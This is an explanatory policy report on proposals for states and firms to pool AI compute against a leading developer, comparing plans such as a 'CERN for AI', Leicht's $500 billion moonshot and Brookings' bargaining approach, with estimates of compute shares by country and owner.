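# Pooling compute across states and firms to balance a leading AI developer

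## What does it mean to pool compute against a leading AI developer?

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A few companies, most of them American, hold most of the compute behind the strongest systems. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet matched the performance of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, Google DeepMind's about 1.6 million and Anthropic's about 1.2 million. JUPITER, a large public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 chips, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo in favour of a joint project.

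Pooling means putting compute, or the money for it, under a shared arrangement. Its advocates hope that states and firms that each lag far behind the leading developer could together keep it from gaining unchecked power. Some want a publicly funded laboratory like CERN, the particle physics centre that many European states run together. Others prefer a company like Airbus, which several states set up to compete with a dominant foreign firm.

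### What developers do with compute

Researchers start work on a new model by testing ideas in small and medium-scale experiments. They then pre-train the model in a very large run, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. After release, the developer runs the model for users, which the industry calls inference.

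AI developers spend only a small part of their research compute budgets on the final training runs of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

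These percentages are based on a simple formula. The cost of a run is the number of operations, divided by the number one chip performs in an hour, times the hourly price of a chip. The number a chip performs depends heavily on how busy the developer can keep it. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 operations on chips with the peak speed of an H100 costs about $22 million if the chips work at 25% of their peak, which is in the normal range for pre-training. At 10%, a plausible figure for reinforcement learning, the same run costs about $56 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model has to generate all those attempts, so a good part of "training" is really inference.

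The rest of the compute goes to serving users, and the split differs between companies. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic puts a larger share into research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use, a figure the filing does not list separately.

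### The case for sharing the bill

Abecassis and colleagues base their economic argument on the difference between inference costs, which grow with the number of users in each country, and development costs, which do not depend on the number of users.

If a model costs F to develop and c per user per year to serve, a state with n users that builds alone pays F + cn. If k states build one model together instead of one each, they save (k − 1)F in total, but their serving costs do not change. The memo projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028. Seven states splitting that evenly would each owe a little under $3 billion, which a mid-sized treasury can afford.

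That is a good argument, but development costs are fixed only in the sense that they don't depend on the number of users. They rise steeply over time because the leader keeps spending more. Anthropic's research and development spending rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's reading. A coalition that agrees to share F this year has to agree again next year to share a much larger F.

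The leader can also spread its costs across its customers. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in that half-year and kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, which pays for much of its research. A coalition without customers of its own can split the costs among its members but has no revenue to offset them. Abecassis and colleagues also recognize this, and argue that high fixed costs and low serving costs push the market towards a few winners.

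The members also have to decide which part of F to share. If they combine their machines only for one final training run, they share between a tenth and a quarter of the research compute bill, based on figures from OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. To share the rest, they would have to do the research together, including the failed experiments, which would require common staff.

A follower may be able to skip some of those experiments, since the leader has already shown what works. It can read publications, listen to rumours, study the leader's model or train on its output. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. The MiniMax result is fragile, because the share drops to about 12% when the company's video models are excluded. They call the evidence inconclusive, as would be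 expected with data from only three companies.

### Balancing a firm and balancing a state

The leader is the developer with the strongest AI systems. A follower is a state or firm that builds or hosts AI but is behind the leader. Many followers are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with substantial AI resources. Abecassis and colleagues call these states "bridge powers". They also define "frontier AI states" by capabilities that, in the United States, belong to private companies. That term treats the state and the companies as one actor, although they can hurt a follower in different ways.

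In June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts. A foreign customer who had prepared only for higher prices would not have been prepared to lose access.

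A coalition could fully counterbalance a leading American developer and still depend on the US government. A competing product is enough to restrain the firm, even if it comes from another American company. But a second American supplier would not protect Germany or South Korea from an order by the US government. That protection requires chips, data centres and models outside the US government's reach, and almost nobody has those. Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops models for robots and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which Brookings points out leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. Abecassis and colleagues concede in a note that sufficient computing power in practice means American-produced chips.

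### Latent and mobilized capacity

In international politics, balancing means that states build up their own strength, or join with others, to keep a state that has become too strong in check. Comparisons of strength have to separate what a state could mobilize from what it already has in the field. For AI, latent capacity is the money, electricity, chips, staff and industry that someone could turn to AI but has not. Mobilized capacity is the compute and staff already working on AI under one direction.

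A company's frontier laboratory may use much less compute than the company owns. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Google's frontier laboratory, DeepMind, used slightly under half of it. Cloud customers and products such as recommender systems used the rest. Ownership is also a poor guide to which developer uses the compute. In 2026 xAI, the developer now inside SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Some of the chips that run a developer's models are on cloud companies' platforms, and the developer may be unable to switch them to research, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

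Claims about what middle powers could do together should be discounted because they are mostly about latent capacity, meaning resources the countries could mobilize but haven't. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes anyone born in Paris or Toronto who now works in San Francisco, so it measures whom a coalition might try to hire back. Most of the money would also still have to be raised. Brookings estimates that a credible effort in industrial AI alone would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funding instruments can supply tens of billions. Leading developers have latent capacity too, but they can usually mobilize it with a decision by one board.

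### Five degrees of pooling

Arrangements for pooling differ in how much control the members hand over. From the least to the most:

1. Shared access to machines. Canada has joined EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which European and partner states buy and share supercomputers, so Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply for time on JUPITER, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.
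2. Joint purchase of computing time. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres that consortia would build and from which public bodies would buy time.
3. One training run across several owners. The French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol work together on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own machines and data and contributes to a common model.
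4. A joint laboratory. On 2 December 2026 seven European states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that will hire its own researchers and choose its own projects.
5. A merger. The Canadian developer Cohere is, in BetaKit's words, "effectively acquiring" Germany's Aleph Alpha.

Real arrangements often combine several of these. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a public consortium that will gather computing time from the member states and own the laboratory, which divides the time among its projects. Firms also take part, and the American chip maker AMD is a founding partner.

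Shared access and joint purchase can make a great deal of compute available without mobilizing any of it in the sense above. A Canadian climate group and a German start-up can use the same supercomputer without working toward a common model. Compute comes under one direction only when the members agree on what to train, and they must then also settle who controls the resulting model.

### What would count as a check

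Under the most demanding reading of "check," a coalition must match the leader's models. It would then have to reproduce the leader's whole research effort, including experiments, which would require a joint laboratory or a merger. No existing effort is near the required size. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, a coalition would need about $25 billion for that year alone. The seven EFAI states are considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. However, EFAI's founders want to work on models of the physical world, simulation and new learning methods, rather than match anyone.

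A coalition could settle for being a fast follower that stays a few months behind the leader. This is far cheaper than trying to match the leader. MiniMax spent about $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai about $216 million, each a few per cent of OpenAI's figure for 2024. One competent developer with enough chips can do this, so the coalition may only need to buy computing time jointly for that developer, and to share a training run across sites if no single site is big enough.

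Abecassis and colleagues think the strategy will fail as AI grows more capable. They expect leading states to stop the release of open models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on security grounds, and followers to fall further behind once AI systems do much of the research. The June directive is consistent with the first prediction, though it concerned access to closed models and the government later withdrew it.

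Brookings sets a more modest goal, enough "capacity, portability, choice, and bargaining power" to keep dependence from turning into subordination. By this standard, a coalition succeeds if its members can switch suppliers and get decent terms. The main means is joint purchasing, supported by stocks of chips and software that can move between clouds. Brookings would add some shared training runs as a fallback and leave applications to national governments and companies. Bargaining power can also come from sources other than compute. Europe, Japan and South Korea make lithography machines and memory chips that the American industry cannot do without, although Brookings advises against using them as a threat. EFAI arguably fits this goal despite its form, since Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes its purpose as reducing reliance on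 American and Chinese providers.

Finally, a state might want only enough compute to defend itself, for instance to run AI systems that find and repair holes in its own software before an attacker uses them. The fixed-cost argument is much weaker here. This kind of defence is mostly inference, and the compute required grows with the number of systems to protect, so two states need about as many chips together as they did separately. Shared access, the loosest degree of pooling, is enough if it comes with guaranteed priority. That is difficult to guarantee because an attack that hits one member may well hit the others in the same week, when they would all need the machines at once. Knowledge is more worth sharing than chips. The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense center* (2026) lists the new centre's aims as sharing best practices,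 anticipating AI advances and developing practical solutions, none of which requires the five states to own chips jointly.

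## Which coalitions have been proposed, and what would they cost?

Plans for pooling compute range from a public laboratory with a budget of about €30 billion to a state-backed company that would need about $500 billion. Much of the difference comes from how close the planners think the members must get to the leader.

### A laboratory for €31.5 billion

Calls for a "CERN for AI" came before any official plan. *CERN for AI* (2024), by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, cites earlier calls from the European research network CLAIRE, the Brussels think tank CEPS and the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Cost estimates in such proposals ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then took up the idea in her political guidelines for 2024 to 2029, proposing a European AI Research Council to "pool all of our resources, similar to the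 approach taken with CERN". One scheme the Commission has since launched along these lines, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, began with a €58 million pilot, according to European Interest's *Commission launches two ambitious AI strategies*.

Juijn and colleagues, writing for the think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), wanted something roughly 500 times larger. Their laboratory would have one talent hub and one to five data centre campuses. It would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two B200 chips. They keep the number of campuses low because chips that train a model together must exchange data at high speed, and they expect training to be too inefficient if every member state hosts a share.

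The three-year budget totals €31.5 billion. The superchips cost €65,000 each, or €13 billion in all, and networking equipment adds €5 billion. Buildings, cooling and power equipment for 470 megawatts of computers cost €6.5 billion, at €14 million per megawatt. The rest is €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year, €1.5 billion for electricity and €1 billion for other running costs. However, the budget's own assumptions imply about €0.9 billion for electricity, at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, and about €5.6 billion for networking, with the stated markups. These two differences cancel, so the total doesn't change.

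Juijn and colleagues want the laboratory to run three to ten research programmes on trustworthy AI, for example on systems with mathematical safety guarantees, rather than compete with American companies at their own method. They argue that it would still need many chips because whichever approach works will need scaling up, running several programmes in parallel takes more compute than running one, and good researchers go where the compute is. If the project failed, it could still rent out the machines.

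The proposed fleet of 400,000 B200s was meant to be competitive by 2026, but the leading developers have since acquired more compute than that. Even if each B200 does the work of three H100s, the fleet would equal 1.2 million H100s, short of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had by December 2025.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes an institution to go with the budget. Its members would be the EU and European Economic Area states, plus close research partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. A board of their representatives would keep final control, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the mission and one on scaling and deployment. The institution would be a joint undertaking under EU law, like EuroHPC.

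### One project with the leaders inside it

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses the same name for a very different project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes that many countries and companies merge their frontier work into one civilian effort, which would eventually become the leading developer itself.

He sets out four steps. The participants would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres together, then pool their safety research and agree on a plan for scaling. Only then would they combine their compute, engineers and algorithmic secrets to build AI well beyond human level. Finally, they would distribute it, mostly as remote access or as smaller, weaker copies. He puts security first because, if the pooled effort started with capabilities, someone would probably steal whatever it produced. He also suggests dividing the algorithmic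 secrets among teams, so that no single leaker could give away everything.

A follower that joined would get access and some say over the rules. Brundage wants to concentrate the capabilities in one place while spreading control over them, for example by requiring wider sign-off for high-stakes decisions or by giving some decisions to people chosen at random.

This is the fullest form of pooling, but it restrains the leader only if the leader agrees to join, which Brundage admits is a big assumption. He leaves commercialization open, is unsure how to handle military uses, and says the idea still lacks a detailed plan. It has no cost estimate because it is more a set of rules for governing the industry than a procurement plan.

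### The followers' blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, whose 29 authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, plan for the followers alone. They compare four ways for a country to get frontier AI, adapting a table from the Public AI Network's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) and adding a joint partnership to it:

- A country that imports closed models pays little at first, but the supplier can cut it off.
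- Open models are cheap too and reduce the dependence, though Abecassis and colleagues put them more than six months behind the closed ones.
- National champions, meaning domestic AI companies that a government backs, are expensive for each country and duplicate each other's infrastructure.
- A multinational partnership gets the best mark on all three criteria: competitiveness, sovereignty and cost.

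The comparison is somewhat uneven because the partnership's scores are a forecast. Countries already import models, adopt open ones and back national champions, so anyone can see how those strategies turn out.

Abecassis and colleagues also claim that the partnership could get to the frontier, or near it, without matching the spending of the leading countries. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which spent less and which they describe as performing "below but comparable to frontier models". But these are single companies following the leader at a distance, the strategy that the memo advises against, so they are better evidence for cheap following than for a joint project at the frontier. The other arguments are that a partnership without shareholders could concentrate on training general models and bet on new algorithms. This may be true, but no such partnership has tried it.

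The memo estimates the cost of the equipment but not of the partnership itself. The leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and would cost $6.6 billion in 2028 if costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year. The leading cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and would cost $20.6 billion in 2028 at 1.9-fold growth a year. These figures cover one run and one cluster, and a leading laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. They may also be too low. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues compare their $1.15 billion estimate for a 2026 run with a forecast of $5–10 billion by Anthropic's chief executive.

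They do not think the members need to fully reach their goal, because a partnership that fell short would still have brought researchers home, collected good data and built infrastructure that companies could use.

### Leicht's $500 billion

Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks that falling short would defeat the purpose. He wrote his essay in June 2026, just after the US order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that a serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. His items add up as follows:

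| Item | Cost ($ billion) | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political compensation | 80 | Payments to voters, industries and regions that bear the costs |
| Staff | 65 | Founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff |
| Rented compute | 25 | Capacity to start work before the new data centres open |
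| Buying existing firms | 25 | Teams and technology from companies such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Energy and grid | 13 | Electricity, grid improvements and new generation |
| Foreign AI agents | 3 | Access to American coding agents for 18 months |
| Total | 486–511 | |

Leicht's estimate of 3 million chips assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American laboratory has scheduled. The project would serve fewer users but might do more research. He says he is no expert on chips and trusts only the order of magnitude. The price works out at $92,000–100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre, compared with about €61,000 ($71,000) in the CFG budget. Leicht expects the project to pay extra because its builders would be inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

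The $25 billion for rented compute would cover only 20 months of a cluster that Anthropic rents from xAI for $1.25 billion a month. Leicht also proposes taking over government supercomputers from the researchers who use them now.

In Leicht's staff budget, perhaps seven founders would share $2.5 billion. The 150 senior researchers would each earn $5–8 million a year, a total of $3–5 billion over four years, though Leicht allows $10 billion. The 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion, and at least $10 billion more would compensate recruits for shares they forfeit on leaving American laboratories. Juijn and colleagues also planned for 3,000 staff, but Leicht's technical staff cost nearly six times as much per person because the project would have to pay in cash what American laboratories pay in shares.

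The $3 billion electricity estimate looks too low. At the price Juijn and colleagues assumed, that would power a 5-gigawatt project for less than a year. Opening the data centres gradually would reduce the bill, but the four-year total is probably still several billion dollars higher than estimated, a small difference in a $500 billion project.

The $80 billion for political compensation has no counterpart in the CFG budget. Leicht expects AI to become unpopular while the project is still years from a result. To ease the backlash, he would spend the money on electricity subsidies, direct payments to people who lose out, and funding for regions that host data centres. He calls this, in effect, a package of bribes, though he adds that some governments are considering such spending anyway.

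Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, and leave room for the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. He doubts those three would join reliably while they depend on American security guarantees. The members would fund a company with a strong founding team, and each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with it. The chips would still be American, and he wants the members to threaten to withhold their own semiconductor supplies if Washington stopped the sales.

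Leicht expects some readers to take his essay as a plan to send to their superiors, and others to take it as a reductio ad absurdum showing that the idea fails because of what it would require. The cost is the same on both readings, which differ on whether governments would ever pay it. He expects that they won't, because cabinets would have to stake their public finances on what they still consider a speculative technical bet. He concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen". For now, he prefers negotiating access to American models and becoming good at using them. He thinks the project makes sense only if frontier AI turns out to be strategically decisive and the United States an unreliable supplier.

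### Why not settle for second place?

One compromise is to spend a fraction of the money on a fast follower, but Leicht argues against this whether or not the US government locks down the best models. If it does, the follower can neither use those models nor train on their output, so it can't see what it is trying to match, and a second-best system does not protect its owner from those who hold the best one. If it doesn't, countries can import the better model and spend their money on using it well.

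Like Abecassis and colleagues, he expects following the leader to get harder as AI does more of the research. A laboratory with the best coding agents of its own improves faster than one that has to buy agents from a competitor, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. A company that is always a few months behind would never have agents good enough to close the gap.

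The dilemma is convincing in its two extreme cases, but the June 2026 order, which the government later lifted, fell between them. A country with a decent model of its own could have used that model as a fallback while the order lasted. Whether the fallback is worth the money depends on how often such interruptions occur, how long they last and how much worse the substitute is. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts consulted by the EU's AI Office called non-frontier models an "imperfect substitute", but an imperfect substitute can still be useful.

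Leicht concedes that fast followers somewhat weaken the bargaining position of American developers, and that they are useful where a customer wants to train a model on confidential data. He would welcome ordinary economic policy that encourages them. But he objects to building one large joint project whose only product is a follower, so he disagrees less than it first appears with those who want a modest fallback.

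### Plans that do not aim for the frontier

Brookings proposes pooling only what needs scale, including training runs, testing facilities, energy investment and carefully governed datasets. A few governments and industrial firms would start the work around Japan's Noetra venture, and others could join later. Members would receive access and intellectual property rights in return for contributing money, technology, energy, data or purchasing commitments. Large allocations would need a supermajority so that no single member could dominate or block them.

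Achieving this modest aim would cost several hundred billion dollars, because the money would have to pay for semiconductors, electricity and the adaptation of whole industries as well as models.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose contributors include the economists Monika Schnitzer and Philippe Aghion, assumes that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. It covers both building European systems and securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on foreign access because a successful European frontier project would cost so much.

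Even so, its investment figures are the largest of all. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports that the strategy asks for €100 billion in commitments and aims to attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, to raise Europe's share of world computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030. The combined sum is more than three times Leicht's total, but the public part alone is less than a quarter of Leicht's total. Private investors would expect paying customers, so much of the new capacity could end up running American models for European users. Hosting that capacity would give Europe some bargaining power, but it wouldn't put the compute under one direction as a joint laboratory would.

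CFG has also moved the joint laboratory to later in its plans. Its *AI Preparedness* puts a CERN for AI under long-term positioning and treats a partnership with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as earlier groundwork.

The table below sets the plans side by side. A dash means that the plan leaves the point open.

| Plan | Aim | Members | Compute | Cost | Control | Timetable |
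|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juijn and colleagues, with CFG's follow-up | Trustworthy AI, with a fleet on the leaders' scale | EU and EEA, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | 200,000 GB200 superchips | €31.5 billion | Board of member states | Competitive by 2026 |
| Brundage | One safe, civilian frontier project for the world | Many countries and companies, leaders included | Participants' combined data centres | – | Shared among governments, companies and the public | Four steps, no dates |
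| Abecassis and colleagues | Frontier models for the followers | Middle powers | Existing and planned public machines, then more | $20.6 billion for a leading cluster in 2028 | Member oversight, independent managers | Next few years |
| Leicht | Parity with the leader | EU, Canada, Australia; others invited | About 3 million chips | About $500 billion | Company owned largely by the states | Frontier model about two years after launch |
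| Brookings | Choice and bargaining power | Europe, Japan and South Korea first | Shared clusters and training runs | Several hundred billion dollars | Supermajority for large allocations | Several years |
| *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* | Guaranteed access to frontier AI | EU and its member states | 15% of world capacity in Europe | €100 billion, plus €1.5 trillion private | – | 2030 |

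### What the names CERN and Airbus imply

CERN and Airbus suggest different designs for a joint AI project, regardless of how well each has worked. CERN is a shared scientific laboratory that states fund in proportion to their means. Its researchers publish their findings, and it isn't expected to make a profit. Airbus is a manufacturer that sells aircraft, guards its designs and has shareholders.

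The CERN model fits worst on secrecy. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely on trade secrets rather than patents, so a laboratory that published everything would be giving its discoveries to a leader that publishes much less. The CFG design therefore has an open tier and a closed one, which would start at levels three and four of a five-level security scale from the American think tank RAND. But only level five is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which are the states such a laboratory has most reason to worry about. Juijn and colleagues acknowledge that the closed tier may have to reach level five later. Brundage wants level five from the start, though he would keep the organization as transparent as possible and restrict access only to the models and the most sensitive methods.

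An Airbus-style company would have no such conflict, because companies routinely keep secrets. Leicht wants to hire from American laboratories partly for the techniques their staff know, which he describes as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. He warns that this will work less well as the laboratories more strictly limit what each employee knows.

Airbus also earns revenue from customers, which a laboratory modelled on CERN need not do. That lack of revenue is a serious gap when costs grow every year, and the CFG plans fill it by adopting much of a company's business model. Juijn and colleagues consider joint EU borrowing, which would oblige the laboratory to pay for itself. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, propose shareholders who would receive dividends from commercialized models. CFG's follow-up adds licence fees and rent from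 spare compute.

To earn revenue, a coalition would still need buyers. Leicht expects the member governments to be the first, and says they may also have to push private firms towards the joint model, which would hurt those firms if it were worse than the American one. Brookings would rely on public purchasing, on which EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year. Airbus had binding launch orders, a balance sheet and responsibility for delivering a product, whereas Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association, little capital and no particular organisation responsible for delivering anything.

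A CERN-style coalition gives its members access, and an Airbus-style one gives them shares. Abecassis and colleagues would scale access to what each member contributes in money, machines, data or people. Leicht likes shares because governments could later sell some and recover part of the cost. He would also restrict early sales, so that a government that left would lose its stake.

The two kinds of ownership are in conflict over whether to release the finished model openly. Open release suits a scientific institution and would help countries that could not afford to join. But it would also let non-members use for free what the members had paid for, and the shares would lose much of their value. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to choose between licensing, central access and open release. The founders would have to choose before the treasuries pay in, because a finance ministry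 that has bought shares will not want to give the product away.

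## How much compute do the followers hold together?

Countries outside the United States and China together host about twice the AI compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But American companies own a large share of that compute, and many of the machines are already in use. The public supercomputers that governments could redirect most easily are tiny by comparison. JUPITER's 24,000 chips amount to a little over 1% of OpenAI's fleet. These figures are estimates and can vary several-fold depending on the method.

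### The count in the Blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues took their figures in October 2025 from a dataset of AI supercomputers kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. In that dataset, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000. They also estimate that the United States has about 75% of world compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that researchers convert a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) by the H100's rate. The seventh generation of Google's TPU chip counts as about 2.3 H100s.

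The three national figures add up to 1.39 million, but Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million in December 2025. The dataset is therefore clearly far from complete.

Epoch AI builds its dataset of computing clusters from public reports about individual sites. Each entry has a location, an owner, a chip count and a rating of how certain the site is. Where a company announces only a site's electricity supply, Epoch AI infers the number of chips from that. In the entry for a planned campus in France, Epoch AI notes that the announced 500,000 chips may be single processors or pairs, which changes the size of the site by a factor of two. The dataset omits clusters that nobody has written about, so staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

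Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI. So the Blueprint's figures cover less than a tenth of the operating total. Its percentages are still usable if the missing machines are spread across countries in the same way as the known ones, but that can't be determined from the dataset.

### Shares by country and by owner in 2026

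Epoch AI has since counted chips in two other ways. One uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. The other starts from chip makers' sales and assigns them to buyers.

| What is counted | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips supplied since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
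| Chips sold by the end of 2025, by owner | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 24%, including other American firms |

The location figures in the middle row come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They understate the current American lead because they average over several years. The United States received 60–63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data.

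The five companies in the last row are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024. Google's quarter of the world total is about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Estimates of the followers' compute depend on what is counted, as China's case shows. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's compute, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate would be 14% of all compute sold by the end of 2025. Measured in electricity, China's share is about 11%, because its chips need more power for the same work.

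The evidence on the middle powers is thinner because Epoch AI's ownership data groups them with smaller American cloud companies, such as CoreWeave. Excluding SpaceX's roughly 3%, this group owns about a fifth of the world's compute, so the middle powers could own at most that much, and they probably own much less.

### Adding up the followers

The most generous estimate counts all compute located in countries other than the United States and China. If those countries' 18% share applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they host about 3.6 million, twice OpenAI's fleet.

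Europe is easier to check, because there is a separate count of its data centres. *Compute Forecast*, from the Europe 2031 scenario project on the continent's AI future, lists known and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts and projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 0.92 million per gigawatt. The world average is lower, about 0.67 million per gigawatt, because it includes older and less efficient chips. At these two rates, Europe's 2 gigawatts would be worth between 1.3 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, close to what OpenAI had a year earlier.

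But OpenAI has kept growing. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. All of Europe's AI data centres together would then have between a third and two-fifths of either company's capacity.

Epoch AI put the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. That is nearly half of Europe's expected total for the end of the year.

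The table below shows how the result changes with the membership.

| Who pools | H100-equivalents | Compared with OpenAI in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER alone | 24,000 | 1% |
| G7 without the US, known clusters only | 79,000 | 5% |
| The same countries, scaled up for missing clusters | about 0.9 million | 50% |
| All AI data centres in Europe, end of 2026 | 1.3–1.8 million | 75–105% |
| All countries except the US and China | about 3.6 million | 2 times |
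| Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI labs | about 4.4 million | 2.5 times |
| The five largest American owners | about 14 million | 8 times |

The scaled-up figure assumes that Epoch AI's dataset misses the same proportion of machines everywhere. On that assumption, the six countries have 5.7% of 16 million operating H100-equivalents. This roughly agrees with the estimate for Europe, which lends it some support, but the two sources are not fully independent because Europe 2031 also uses Epoch AI's cluster data.

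### A coalition of firms would be much larger

The last two rows of the table describe an alternative to a coalition of states. Meta alone owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice what all of Europe hosted. If the aim is only to keep one developer from getting far ahead, its American competitors already have enough compute to do that without building more.

The followers have little reason to pool their compute. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. SpaceX, whose own AI laboratory trails both, rents data centres to Anthropic. The companies with the most chips therefore earn money from the developers that a coalition would want to restrain. A group of American firms also would not help a government worried about what Washington might order those firms to do.

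A coalition of states, by contrast, can raise taxes and pass laws but has few chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five large American companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology firms. Abecassis and colleagues value the EU's commitments to AI computing at more than €20 billion, or about $23 billion, which the American companies would spend in eleven days at the projected rate. Leicht's $500 billion moonshot, spread over four years, would come to $125 billion a year, about a sixth of the American companies' projected spending for 2026.

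Not all of that $764 billion buys AI chips, and much of it funds capacity sold to cloud customers. A fairer comparison would cover only research and training, but companies rarely publish those figures.

Most of the growth in compute outside the United States and China is likely to be outside Europe too. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts at announced sites of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, and projects that Europe will have 21 gigawatts by 2031. A coalition of Europe, Japan and Canada would therefore leave out much of the compute that followers plan to build. A coalition that included the Gulf states would have to trust them with a share of the control.

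### Why the totals overstate usable strength

Most of these machines already have users. JUPITER serves scientists and companies from many countries, and commercial data centres have contracts with customers. Epoch AI noted in spring 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A government that commandeered its national machines would take them from its own researchers and firms. According to the American think tank CNAS (2026), chip production had become the main limit on new data centres by 2026, so the government couldn't quickly buy replacements either.

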